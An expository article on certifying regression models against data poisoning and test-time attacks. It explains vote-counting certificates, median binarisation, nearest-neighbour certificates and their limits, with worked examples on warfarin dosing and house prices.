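# Carrying certified robustness from binary classifiers over to regression

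## What a robustness certificate says about a class and about a number

Research on certified robustness tries to prove how far an attacker can push a machine learning model's predictions. A classifier predicts one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, while a regressor predicts a number, such as a dose or a price. A robustness certificate is a proof that a prediction stays within stated limits under every attack allowed by the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and how much of it. Researchers proved most certificates for classifiers first, often by counting votes. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) still describe regression as less explored.

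### Two places to attack

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on predictive models by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts, deletes or alters examples before the model learns from them. In a test-time attack, which NIST calls evasion, the attacker alters the input to a model that has finished learning.

Warfarin dosing gives an example of data poisoning. Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. Too much leads to bleeding and too little to clotting. Fifty-nine contributors assembled a public dataset for predicting the right dose, each supplying about 1.7% of the records on average, so one dishonest contributor could do as much damage as the following attack. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) added 2% of false records, each pairing plausible patient data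 with a dose from the opposite end of the allowed range, and trained seven kinds of model. The typical model's average error rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the share of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by about 21%.

A test-time attack changes the input but not the model or its training data. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which some pixels in a photograph of an 80 km/h speed limit sign are changed by at most 3 steps on a scale of 256. The change is barely visible, but it makes the classifier read the sign as 30 km/h.

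### A proof, or a good record so far

Most defences against such attacks come with no proof. Their designers test them against known attacks and report the results. NIST warns that many defences are adopted because they seem to work in practice, and that new attacks may defeat them.

In regression this has already happened. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) introduced TRIM, a defence for linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the input features. TRIM fits a model to part of the data, keeps the training points with the smallest errors, fits again to those, and repeats until the error stops changing. Against every attack its designers built, it kept the model's error within 1% of the error without poisoning, and they presented it as highly resilient. Two years later Müller and colleagues found that this resilience depends on telling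 TRIM what fraction of the data is poisoned. If the estimate is too low, some poison stays in, and if it is too high, TRIM discards good data. In Müller and colleagues' warfarin test, an older method, Huber regression, which limits the pull of points with large errors, looked almost immune, with its error rising from 8.40 to 8.46.

Then came attackers who try not to stand out. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, chose poisoned points to maximise

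α × (error of the poisoned model) − (1 − α) × (detectability of the points),

with both terms scaled to comparable size. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 almost only about stealth. To measure detectability, they drew two lines parallel to the honest regression line, one above it and one below, at the distance by which ordinary data points typically miss it. Points along either line score as hard to detect. They sit inside the normal scatter of the data, and in sufficient numbers they still tilt the fit. A defence that discards points with large errors keeps these and may throw out honest points instead.

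The team ran the attack on four datasets (loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use), with linear models on all four and neural networks on two. They tested the defences TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for training points with an unusual influence on learning. When the attack prioritised stealth, most of these defences left the model with a larger test error than no defence, although the attacker did not know which defence was in place. Huber regression did poorly at every level of stealth on all but one dataset. The team warns of "a false sense of security", which seems fair. Each stealthy poisoned point does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them, but they may be easy to add where many sensors share one vulnerability.

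Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a replacement, BayesClean, which rejects points that fall outside the model's uncertainty band. It beats most of the older defences once more than roughly 20 to 30% of the data is poisoned. This evidence, too, comes from tests against particular attacks.

A certificate applies equally to stealthy and blatant poison. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the learner and the defence, and who can insert any examples and delete any others. The only limit is on the total number of insertions and deletions. The certified robustness R is the number of such changes that a prediction provably withstands. The certificate guarantees nothing beyond R, and for some predictions R is zero. The 2026 study did not test any voting-based certificates,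 so its results are not evidence against them.

### Counting votes for a class

Suppose a classifier decides between two classes by majority among 11 votes. The votes might be the labels of the 11 most similar training examples, or the outputs of 11 separately trained models. Nine say "spam" and two say "not spam". An attacker who flips one vote makes it 8 to 3, two flips make it 7 to 4, and three make it 6 to 5. The answer is still "spam". The fourth flip makes it 5 to 6, and the answer changes. Three flips are therefore safe, whichever votes the attacker picks and however the attacker manages to flip them. For an odd number of votes T the rule is

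R = (votes for the winner) − ⌈T/2⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 9 − 6 = 3.

That is a count of votes, while the threat model is defined in terms of changed training examples. Connecting the two requires a limit on how many votes a single changed example can affect. If it can affect at most one, then a prediction that stays the same after any three votes flip also stays the same after any three changes to the training data.

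### A number needs a tolerance

The voting argument uses two facts about classes that fail for numbers.

Einziger and colleagues give definitions of robustness for both classifiers and regressors. A classifier is robust at an input if every input within distance ε of it gets the same class. A regressor is robust at an input if every input within distance ε of it gets an output that differs from the original output by at most δ. The classifier's definition needs no δ because a class either changes or does not. Almost any disturbance moves a real-valued prediction slightly, so requiring no movement would leave hardly anything to certify. Somebody therefore has to choose a tolerance interval, the range of outputs that counts as safe or correct for that prediction.

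The application determines how wide the interval of acceptable predictions should be. Müller and colleagues accepted a warfarin dose within 20% of the right one. Hammoudeh and Lowd allowed errors of 15% for house and diamond prices, 3 °C for ground temperature and 3 years for life expectancy. A wider interval makes every certificate look stronger, so a certified percentage means little without its tolerance. The R for the whole interval is the smaller of the R for its upper limit and the R for its lower limit.

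A corrupted binary vote can only switch to the other class, whereas a corrupted number can take any value. If a regressor averages 11 votes, an attacker who controls one of them can set the average to any value, even if 9 of the 11 original votes agreed.

### Where to centre the interval

An interval also needs a middle, and research papers use two different ones.

Hammoudeh and Lowd centred the range of acceptable predictions on the true value. A prediction then has a large R only if it is accurate and hard for an attacker to change. This suits certified accuracy, the share of test predictions that provably stay within tolerance at a given attack budget. But the true value is known only for a test set, not for a new patient, whose correct dose the model has to estimate.

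Zhang and Frank's certificate bounds how far the output can move from the model's own prediction on the unaltered input. Anyone running the model can compute it immediately, but it covers only stability.

Suppose a patient's right dose is 40 milligrams a week, the tolerance is 20%, and the model predicts 46. An interval centred on the true value runs from 32 to 48, so an attack that adds 3 milligrams moves the prediction outside it. An interval centred on the prediction runs from 36.8 to 55.2, so an attacker could raise the predicted dose to 55, more than a third too high, and stay inside it. If the model had predicted 60, the truth-centred certificate would have failed before any attack, while the prediction-centred one might be excellent, because it only limits how far an attack can move the prediction, even a wrong one. Figures from the two kinds of certificate therefore do not belong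 in one ranking.

Some applications set fixed limits instead, such as a maximum dose. These limits can also be used in deployment, because checking an output against them doesn't require knowing the true value.

### How far five numbers can move

If averaging the votes doesn't work, we can try summarising them by their median or another percentile. Five votes from Hammoudeh and Lowd's 2023 talk on their method, 2.2, 3.1, 4.2, 5.0 and 6.1, have a mean of 4.12 and a median, or middle value, of 4.2. The median is the 50th percentile. The 80th percentile is the smallest value with at least 80% of the votes at or below it, which here is 5.0.

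Now let an attacker replace some of the five with any numbers.

| Values replaced | Possible mean | Possible median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.12 | 4.2 |
| 1 | any number | 3.1 to 5.0 |
| 2 | any number | 2.2 to 6.1 |
| 3 | any number | any number |

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that an attacker must replace to push a statistic arbitrarily far. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives it as 1/n for the mean of n values and ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n for the median, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. These are 1/5 and 3/5 for five values, and they approach 0 and 1/2 as n grows. Other percentiles are easier to push in one direction than the other. With five values, two replacements can push the 80th percentile up without limit, but pushing it down without limit takes four.

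A high breakdown point is necessary here but not sufficient. Two replacements don't break the median down, but they can move it from 4.2 to 6.1, which is a failure for a user who can tolerate a shift of only 1.3 in either direction. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines the quantity this user needs, which is the smallest fraction of observations that an attacker must change to move a statistic by a chosen amount. For the median above and a shift of 1.3, that fraction is 2/5, because one replacement moves the median by at most 1.1 and two can move it by 2.0. The median is therefore safe against at most one change, so R = 1. In the limit where the chosen amount grows without bound, the fraction equals the classical breakdown point.

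### One prediction or the average

All the certificates so far are pointwise, meaning that each concerns a single prediction. Much of the earlier work on robust regression instead limited an average, usually the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. A mean squared error of 4 over 100 patients can occur when every dose is off by 2, or when 99 doses are perfect and one is off by 20.

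The theorem behind TRIM bounds an average error. Let α now be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, with α < 1. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, on some subset containing a share 1 − α of the clean training data, the best solution to TRIM's optimisation problem has a mean squared error of at most (1 + α/(1 − α)) times the training loss without poisoning. With one poisoned point for every five clean ones, that is 1.25 times the clean loss on 80% of the clean data. The theorem doesn't bound the error on the other 20% or identify those points, so it doesn't protect any particular patient. It also applies only to the best possible solution, and the algorithm may stop at a local optimum.

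Later work extends guarantees on average error to neural networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tracks upper and lower bounds on a network's mean squared error throughout training. On household electricity data, these bounds stayed informative even when all 10,000 examples in the dataset could be poisoned. This is possible only because the threat model also limits how much the attacker can alter each example.

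Some older methods did give pointwise guarantees, but only under assumptions about the data, several of which Jagielski and colleagues list. Chen and colleagues assumed that features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, and that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve. Feng and colleagues made the same assumption about extreme values. Liu and colleagues assumed that features essentially vary in only a few directions. An attacker need not respect these assumptions, and the user usually cannot check whether they hold. TRIM's theorem requires no such assumption, but like much of this work it applies only to linear models.

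Hammoudeh and Lowd knew of no earlier method that certified individual regression predictions against poisoning without assumptions about the data or the model. Their method takes the median of the votes and uses only which side of a threshold each vote is on.

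## Turning real-valued votes into binary votes with a threshold

With two classes, a majority vote is a median. If "spam" is −1 and "not spam" is +1, then when an odd number of votes is sorted, the middle one always belongs to the majority. To flip a majority for spam, an attacker has to move the median from −1 past 0 to +1, so a certificate for two-class voting is also a certificate about a median. Hammoudeh and Lowd built their regression method on this observation.

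Hammoudeh and Lowd's poster *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification* compares classification and regression with an example of each. In the first, five models classify a picture, and four vote "dog" and one votes "cat", so R = 1. In the second, five models estimate the price of a house at $22,000, $31,000, $40,000, $52,000 and $61,000. The prediction is the median, $40,000, and the user wants a proof that it stays at or below a threshold ξ of $55,000. Four estimates are at or below the threshold and one is above it, so R is again 1. If an attacker replaces the lowest estimate with a billion dollars, the median rises to $52,000, which is still below the threshold. If the attacker also replaces the next lowest, the median rises to $61,000, which is above it.

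Binarisation turns the second case into the first by subtracting ξ from each vote and keeping only the sign. A vote equal to ξ counts as −1, which is the safe side. This works because the median of T votes, for odd T, is the ⌈T/2⌉-th smallest, so it is at most ξ exactly when at least ⌈T/2⌉ of the votes are at most ξ. This can be checked by counting the −1 votes.

By Hammoudeh and Lowd's Lemma 6, if the median starts at or below ξ, the real-valued votes with threshold ξ and the binarised votes with threshold 0 have the same R. This is because their rules for computing R use the total number of votes T, the number V at or below ξ and, in one rule, a measure of how hard each vote is to change. Binarisation changes none of these.

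When the limit is 5.4, the threshold treats votes of 5.3 and 2 alike. The threat model lets the attacker replace a vote with any number, so 5.3 is no easier to raise above the limit than 2. If some votes are harder to change than others, the costs account for the difference.

### Three ways to count changes

All three rules are easiest to follow in terms of the lead, which is the number of votes at or below ξ minus the number above it, or 2V − T. If the lead is at least 1, the median is at most ξ.

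**Swaps.** Sometimes the number of votes is fixed, as with a set number of neighbours or submodels, and the attacker can only replace one vote with another. Each swap takes at most one vote from the safe side, so the rule for majority votes carries over, with V in place of the votes for the winner:

R = V − ⌈T/2⌉.

The bound is tight, because one more swap to a huge value pushes the median over.

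**Insertions and deletions.** In other models the number of votes can grow or shrink, for instance when the votes are all the training examples within some distance of the input. The attacker's best insertion is a huge value and the best deletion is the smallest vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the two have the same effect on the median. Either one reduces the lead by 1, whereas a swap reduces it by 2, being a deletion and an insertion at once. The lead can fall from 2V − T to 1 before the guarantee lapses, so

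R = 2V − T − 1.

This is twice the R for swaps when T is odd.

**Weighted swaps.** Now let each vote have a cost, which is the number of training changes needed to push that vote above ξ. The attacker has to push V − ⌈T/2⌉ + 1 safe votes over the threshold and will naturally choose the cheapest. R is one less than the price of doing so:

R = (sum of the V − ⌈T/2⌉ + 1 smallest costs among the votes at or below ξ) − 1.

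If every cost is 1, this reduces to the rule for plain swaps.

Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate all three with the votes {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and ξ = 5.4, so T = 5, V = 4 and the lead is 3. One swap gives {3, 4, 5, 6, ∞}, whose median of 5 is still acceptable. A second swap raises the median to 6, which exceeds ξ, so R = 4 − 3 = 1. Two insertions give {2, 3, 4, 5, 6, ∞, ∞}, whose median is also 5. A third raises the median to 5.5, the average of the two middle votes, so R = 8 − 5 − 1 = 2.

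For the weighted case, suppose the five votes take 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 changes to swap. The attacker needs two swaps, which take at least 3 + 4 = 7 changes, so R = 6. A cruder calculation would count only the changes for swaps that the median can survive. The median can survive one swap, and the easiest takes 3 changes, so this calculation would certify only R = 3. The larger radius holds because an attacker with 6 changes has only 3 left after the first swap, and the second needs at least 4.

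The original printed statement of this rule mistakenly uses the total number of votes instead of the number at or below ξ. Taken literally, it would give R = 11 in the example. The proof and the theorem that applies the rule to ensembles both use the correct number. Hammoudeh's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, repeats the error when it restates the rule, although the worked example beside it correctly gives 6.

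### Lower limits and intervals

The argument for an upper limit also covers a lower one, because a prediction is at least ξ exactly when its negative is at most −ξ, and negating every vote also negates the median. In practice, this means counting the votes at or above the lower limit and using the same formulas. Only the number of changes needed to push each vote across the limit has to be recalculated, since pushing a vote below a lower limit may take more or fewer changes than pushing it above an upper one.

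R for an interval is the smaller of the two one-sided values, because an attacker gains nothing by raising some votes while lowering others, which moves the median in opposite directions. For the example votes and the interval from 2.6 to 5.4, four votes satisfy each limit, so R for swaps is 1. If the lower limit is raised to 3.5, only three votes satisfy it, so R drops to 0 for that end and therefore for the whole interval.

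Binarising once, by marking each vote as inside or outside the interval, is simpler but certifies less robustness. Only the votes 3, 4 and 5 lie between 2.6 and 5.4, so the inside votes lead by one, which would give R = 0 instead of 1. The vote of 2 is outside the interval, but it still helps keep the median from rising above 5.4, and using two separate counts takes this into account.

### The same votes at other thresholds

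Nothing in the model has to change when the user picks another ξ. The same five votes therefore give a whole family of certificates:

| Upper limit ξ | Votes at or below ξ | R, swaps | R, insertions or deletions | R, weighted swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 4 | 0 to 2 | none | none | none |
| 4 to just under 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 to just under 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

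When ξ is below 4, there is nothing to certify because the median already exceeds the limit. Above 4, R rises one step each time ξ passes another vote, until ξ has passed them all. The last column uses fixed costs to keep the example simple. With a real model, the costs would tend to rise with ξ too, since a higher threshold is never easier to reach.

Read from right to left, the table shows how far an attacker with a given budget can raise the prediction. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026), a paper on removing the influence of deleted data from a model, similarly finds that the shift m data points can cause in a median depends on the gap between the median and the value ⌈m/2⌉ places away. The prediction is therefore hard to move when the votes are close to the median.

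The bottom row also agrees with the median's breakdown point of three replacements out of five. *Finite sample breakdown point of multivariate regression depth median* (Zuo, 2020) gives a second version of the breakdown point for added data, under which the median of five votes breaks down at the fifth addition, when the added values make up half of the ten. The 2 and the 4 in the table are each one less than these breakdown counts of three and five.

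Although a single threshold discards the size of every vote, the votes can be recovered exactly from the results at all thresholds. *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters* (Marcondes, Alves and Hashimoto, 2026) uses this fact in image processing, where pixel values are whole numbers. With whole-number thresholds starting at 1, a majority of the example votes reach 1, 2, 3 and 4, but not 5 or anything higher. Counting the thresholds that a majority reach gives the median, 4. The same procedure gives the minimum, the maximum or any other rank if the majority is replaced by a different required number of votes.

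### What the argument needs

The reduction works when the output is a single number, that number is the median or another percentile of the votes, and the classifier's certificate depends only on vote counts and costs.

Points in a plane have no natural order, so "at or below ξ" has no meaning for a model that predicts a location on a map. One can still take the median of each coordinate and certify it against its own limits. The smallest R among these certificates holds for the whole prediction, because each certificate already allows R votes to be arbitrary. This keeps the prediction inside a rectangle, but it guarantees a maximum distance only if the rectangle fits inside the permitted circle. The medians can also combine into an output that no model voted for. If three models assign the probabilities (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to three outcomes, the coordinate medians are (0,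 0, 0), which is not a valid set of probabilities because it doesn't sum to 1. Some medians treat several numbers jointly, but they can be less robust. Zuo studied one for the coefficients of a regression line, and it withstands at most about a third of bad data in large samples, compared with half for the ordinary median.

The votes can be combined using any percentile. If the prediction is the k-th smallest vote, it stays at or below ξ as long as at least k votes do, so R for swaps is V − k. The 80th percentile of the five example votes is the fourth smallest, 5, and at ξ = 5.4 its R is 0, one less than the median's. The corresponding binary classifier then requires at least k votes out of T instead of a majority.

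*On the representation of stack operators by mathematical morphology* (Marcondes, 2025) gives the general condition, again for images. Thresholding before combining gives the same result as thresholding afterwards, at every threshold, exactly when the binary rule is increasing, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Percentiles and weighted medians meet this condition, although weighted medians would need a different count. Edge detection fails it, because brightening a pixel can make an edge disappear.

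Thresholding doesn't work for the mean either. The votes {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 60} give the same binary votes at ξ = 5.4 and have the same median, but their means are 4 and 14.8. Binarised votes therefore can't show whether the mean is acceptable, even before an attack. If votes are unbounded, changing one vote can also set the mean to any value, so R is 0 for every finite ξ.

If every vote must lie between a and b, the mean becomes certifiable by a different calculation. One swap changes one vote by at most b − a, and so changes the mean by at most (b − a)/T. A mean that starts at or below ξ is then safe against at least

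⌊T(ξ − mean)/(b − a)⌋

swaps. The user has to fix a and b before seeing the data, or the attacker can stretch them. For the five example votes on a scale from 0 to 10, one swap can move the mean by up to 2. The gap between the mean of 4 and the limit of 5.4 is only 1.4, so the formula gives R = 0. That is also the true value, since replacing the 2 with a 10 makes the mean 5.6.

Differential privacy, which adds noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person, uses the same worst-case shift to decide how much noise is enough. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) gives this shift as (b − a)/T for the mean and b − a for the median. The median does worse here than in the results above because the shift is calculated for the worst possible set of votes. *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential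 Privacy* (2021) describes that case, in which just over half of the values sit at the lower bound and the rest at the upper. With 51 votes at 0 and 50 at 10, the median is 0, and changing one vote from 0 to 10 makes it 10. The mean is 4.95, and it takes five such changes to push it past 5.4. So with bounded votes, the mean can have the better certificate when the votes are badly split. The median does better when they agree, as one hopes they will when models answer the same question. Without bounds, the 2021 paper notes, the worst-case shift is infinite for both. A certificate for the median avoids this problem because it depends only on the votes actually observed.

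The last condition, that the certificate uses only counts and costs, fails in one place in Hammoudeh and Lowd's work. The R given by their rule for insertions and deletions can be too low by one. When the lead falls to exactly 0, the median is the midpoint of the two middle votes, which may or may not exceed ξ. In the example, that midpoint is 5.5, so the third insertion pushes the median above the limit at ξ = 5.4 but not at ξ = 5.6, although V is 4 in both cases. Their supplement gives an exact formula, which adds 1 to R whenever the midpoint does not exceed ξ.

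That formula works on the actual votes but not on binarised ones. The midpoint of −1 and +1 is 0, which counts as safe, so at ξ = 5.4 the formula would certify three insertions when only two are safe. Lemma 6 therefore holds for the simpler, slightly pessimistic rule but not for the exact count. The simpler rule loses at most one insertion or deletion, which is a small loss, whereas a certifier that counts ties as safe can certify too many changes when it is given only signs.

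### Whether regression is really no harder

Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude that certified regression "can be viewed as no harder than certified classification". They mean this in the computer science sense that an efficient method for certifying classification can also be used to certify regression. The claim is correct for the counting step, since certifying an interval takes one pass over the votes for each limit and two runs of an existing certifier. The converse also holds, because a two-class classifier is a regressor whose votes are all −1 or +1, so the two counting problems are equally hard. The same argument applies to voting defences against test-time attacks.

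Thresholding the votes leaves only two classes, however, and some improvements to classifiers require more. Hammoudeh's dissertation mentions run-off elections, a way of combining submodels that can raise certified robustness by several percentage points. In a run-off, the submodels vote again between the two leading classes. Binarised votes have only two classes from the start, so a second round would not help.

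The user also chooses the tolerance ξ in this reduction. When Hammoudeh and Lowd varied ξ on four regression datasets in 2022, certified accuracy generally rose roughly linearly with ξ and then levelled off.

Accuracy is the larger difficulty. A vote for "dog" is right or wrong, but a numerical vote is useful only to the extent that its error is small compared with the tolerance. Suppose the votes of 101 submodels follow a bell curve centred on the true value. If the tolerance equals one standard deviation, about 85 votes satisfy each limit, and R for swaps is about 34. R falls to about 19 at half that tolerance and to about 3 at a tenth of it. A shared bias lowers R further. If all the submodels also overestimate by one standard deviation, only about half the votes fall below the upper limit even at the widest of these tolerances, and R is close to 0.

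Switching from the mean to the median usually reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. In 20 comparisons without any attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found the median more accurate in 11, equal in 4 and less accurate in 5. The biggest loss was in nearest-neighbour prediction of ground temperature, where the mean was within 3 °C of the truth for 33.2% of test cases and the median for 24.6%. More recently, *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* reported that the median can give better results in practice even though it requires more privacy noise.

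## Nearest-neighbour regression with poisoned training data

The median rule is simplest to apply to nearest-neighbour models, because they already predict by vote, with the training labels as the votes. To classify an input, k-nearest-neighbours (kNN) predicts the most common label among the k training examples most similar to it. Radius-nearest-neighbours (rNN) instead uses all the training examples within a fixed distance r of the input. Training either model just means storing the data, so an attacker can change a prediction only by changing which examples are the neighbours or what their labels are.

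### The certificate for classes

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved that this voting is certifiably robust as it stands. Suppose label a wins with s_a votes and the runner-up b has s_b. Adding, removing or altering one training example changes at most one neighbour, so a loses at most one vote and b gains at most one. After e changes the gap has shrunk by at most 2e. The prediction is therefore safe against

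R = ⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1

changes, where t is 1 if a tie between the two labels goes to a, and 0 if it goes to b. With 9 votes against 2, R = 3.

The proof needs a fixed rule for breaking ties between equally distant neighbours. Software usually breaks ties at random, so the neighbours can differ between two runs even without an attack. Jia and colleagues break ties by ranking the training examples in an order that poisoning cannot change, for instance by a cryptographic hash of each example.

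The certificate was tested in 2020 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with k = 5,000. It was compared with two ensemble methods, with all the methods tuned to similar accuracy without an attack. Bagging trains many models on random samples of the data, and deep partition aggregation (DPA) trains one model on each of many separate parts. With 1,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training examples poisoned, the certified accuracy of rNN was 22.9% higher than that of bagging and 40.8% higher than that of DPA. One reason is that a poisoned example can corrupt only one vote in nearest neighbours. In bagging it can corrupt every model whose sample includes it, and in DPA an altered example can corrupt two models, the one that loses the old version and the one that receives the new.

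### From labels to prices

Nearest-neighbour regression normally averages the neighbours' values. One false value can move that average by any amount, so Hammoudeh and Lowd take the median instead and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

Suppose the 11 past sales most similar to a house on the market went for these prices, in thousands of dollars:

228, 239, 246, 251, 255, 260, 266, 271, 278, 298, 340.

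The median is 260, and the user accepts any prediction within 10% of it, from 234 to 286. This interval is centred on the prediction, so the certificate covers the prediction's stability, not its accuracy.

| Limit | Sales within the limit | R with k = 11 | R with a fixed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most $286,000 | 9 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 18 − 11 − 1 = 6 |
| At least $234,000 | 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 20 − 11 − 1 = 8 |
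| Both | | 3 | 6 |

With k fixed at 11, a false sale that is similar enough to the house enters the neighbourhood and pushes out the least similar of the 11, so an insertion acts as a swap. A deletion does too, because the twelfth most similar sale moves in, but the attacker can't choose that sale's price. In the worst case, three false sales with extremely high prices displace the three cheapest houses, and the median rises to 278. A fourth raises it to 298, which is outside the tolerance.

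Now suppose the same 11 sales are all those within a fixed distance of the house. A false sale is added without displacing any of the others. Six false sales bring the total to 17, and the median is again 278. Deleting the six cheapest houses has the same effect. A seventh change moves the median to 288, halfway between 278 and 298, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Hammoudeh and Lowd note that counting this way roughly doubles the R that Jia and colleagues' formula gives for rNN. Some of the doubling is a change of units, because Jia and colleagues count an altered record as one change, while Hammoudeh and Lowd count it as a deletion plus an insertion. In the house example, the guarantee covers three altered records under either count, and also with k fixed. The guarantee does improve against an attacker who can only add records, or only remove them. The older formula treats every addition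 as also removing a vote, which is right for a fixed k but too pessimistic for a fixed radius.

A drawback of a fixed radius is that the number of votes depends on where the house is. An unusual house with three past sales in range has R = 2 at best, and one with none gets no prediction.

The rule for fixed k can also be pessimistic, because it assumes that each false sale displaces a house within the limit, whereas a false sale actually displaces the least similar house. Suppose the two houses above $286,000 are the least similar of the 11, and the next several sales outside the neighbourhood are all below the limit. The first two false sales then replace those two expensive houses, so the attacker needs six changes to break the upper limit instead of four. Checking for this takes little computation if the neighbours are already sorted by distance.

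### Why the two certificates agree

Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that with two classes and an odd k, their R is the same as Jia and colleagues'. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. An odd number of votes cannot tie, and the gap between the two labels is odd, so the tie-breaking term t makes no difference:

R = (s_a − s_b + 1)/2 − 1.

The votes add up to k, so s_b = k − s_a. Substituting gives

R = (2s_a − k + 1)/2 − 1 = s_a − (k + 1)/2 = s_a − ⌈k/2⌉,

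which is the regression rule, with votes for the winner in place of votes within the limit. (The last line of the printed proof has a plus sign where it needs this minus.)

For nearest neighbours, the link between the two problems is closer than this equation suggests. The model chooses neighbours by their features, without using their labels. If the price of every past sale were replaced with one of two labels, "at most $286,000" or "above", Jia and colleagues' classifier would therefore use the same 11 houses and count the same nine votes. This doesn't hold for most other models, because training them on these labels instead of the prices would produce different models.

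### Certifying several predictions together

The certificates so far are computed separately for each test input, as if the attacker could choose a different poisoned dataset for each one. A real attacker must use the same poisoned dataset for all of them, and Jia and colleagues use this constraint to prove stronger results for groups of test inputs.

Suppose rNN correctly classifies two digits, a 3 and an 8, each by a gap of five votes, and ties go against it. Each prediction has R = 2, so an attacker who alters three training examples may be able to break either one. Three altered examples can give the runner-up at most three extra votes, so closing the gap on the 3 also requires removing at least two votes for "3". Breaking the 8 likewise requires removing at least two votes for "8". Breaking both would therefore take at least four altered examples, so at least one prediction remains correct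 when the attacker alters only three. Certified accuracy on the pair is 50%, compared with 0% when each prediction is certified separately. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, joint certification raised the certified accuracy of rNN by 15.1%, a large part of its lead over bagging.

The argument requires a fixed radius. With a fixed k, each new neighbour pushes out an existing one, so the number of examples the attacker removed no longer limits how many votes the winner has lost. The argument also requires the test inputs to have different predicted labels, so that removing one example takes a vote from at most one of them.

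The second requirement is the obstacle for regression. A past sale at $250,000 supports the claim that one house's predicted price stays below $286,000, and also the claim that another's stays below $310,000. If the attacker deletes that sale, both predictions lose a vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd carry over only the certificates for single predictions, and nobody appears to have proved a joint certificate for nearest-neighbour regression. Later work extends joint certificates to other classifiers. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) covers bagging, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers neural networks with poisoned labels, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers DPA.

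Geometry gives a weaker joint guarantee. If two test houses are more than 2r apart, no training record can be within r of both, so each insertion or deletion affects at most one of the two predictions. If both have R = 6, breaking both predictions takes at least 14 changes, at least 7 for each. This helps only if many test points are that far apart, and fewer are as r increases.

### What a large k costs

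R can never exceed (k − 1)/2, because that is its value when every neighbour is within the limit. A user who fears 50 poisoned records needs k to be at least 101. But the extra neighbours are less similar to the house, and their prices say less about it. If p is the share of neighbours within the limit, then

R ≈ k(p − ½).

In the example, p is 82% and R is 3. If the user widens the search to 101 sales and p drops to 60%, R rises to 61 − 51 = 10 but is still far below the maximum of 50. If the user widens it to 1,001 sales and only 501 are within the limit, R is 0.

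In 2020, Jia and colleagues found the same trade-off on images. A larger k lowered accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy then fell more slowly as the number of poisoned examples grew. A larger r had the same effect.

To maximise robustness, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) set k to about half the size of the training set, which allows R to reach about a quarter of the data. On their dataset of roughly 2,600 home sales in Ames, each prediction was the median of about 1,300 sales. About 54% of these predictions were within 15% of the true price, compared with 90% for an uncertified model built from decision trees.

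### When the attacker can influence the settings

The theorems take k, the distance measure and the features as given. In practice, people often choose k by cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts, predicts each part from the others with every candidate k, and keeps the k with the smallest error. Poisoned training data can therefore change which k is chosen.

Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, call this indirect influence. In their illustration, the poisoned example is not among the input's three nearest neighbours, so it has no vote. But its presence changes the best k from 3 to 5, and the two extra neighbours change the predicted label. They call Jia and colleagues' approach unsound for ignoring such cases. The theorem is correct for a k fixed beforehand, but it doesn't cover a procedure that also tunes k on the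 same untrusted data.

Indirect influence can be worse in regression. A misclassified example counts as one error, however absurd its label, while a squared error has no ceiling. Suppose the attacker inserts one false sale at price Y, and the model with k neighbours would predict m_k for that house. When cross-validation reaches the false sale, its squared error is

(Y − m_k)² = Y² − 2Y·m_k + m_k².

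The Y² term is the same for every k. If Y is large enough, differences in the term −2Y·m_k outweigh all the genuine errors in the data, and cross-validation picks whichever k gives the highest prediction for the false house, whose location the attacker chooses. This assumes every candidate k is at least 3, since with k = 1 the false sale would also ruin the predictions for houses near it. So one false record, which could move a median of 11 neighbours by only one place, may be enough to determine how many neighbours the median uses.

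A user can avoid this by fixing k in advance or tuning it on data that the attacker cannot alter. If neither is possible, the user can compute R for every candidate k and report the smallest, which is still valid because the k chosen using the poisoned data will be one of the candidates. The list then has to exclude small values. At k = 1, a single false sale can determine the prediction, so R = 0 and the whole certificate would be 0.

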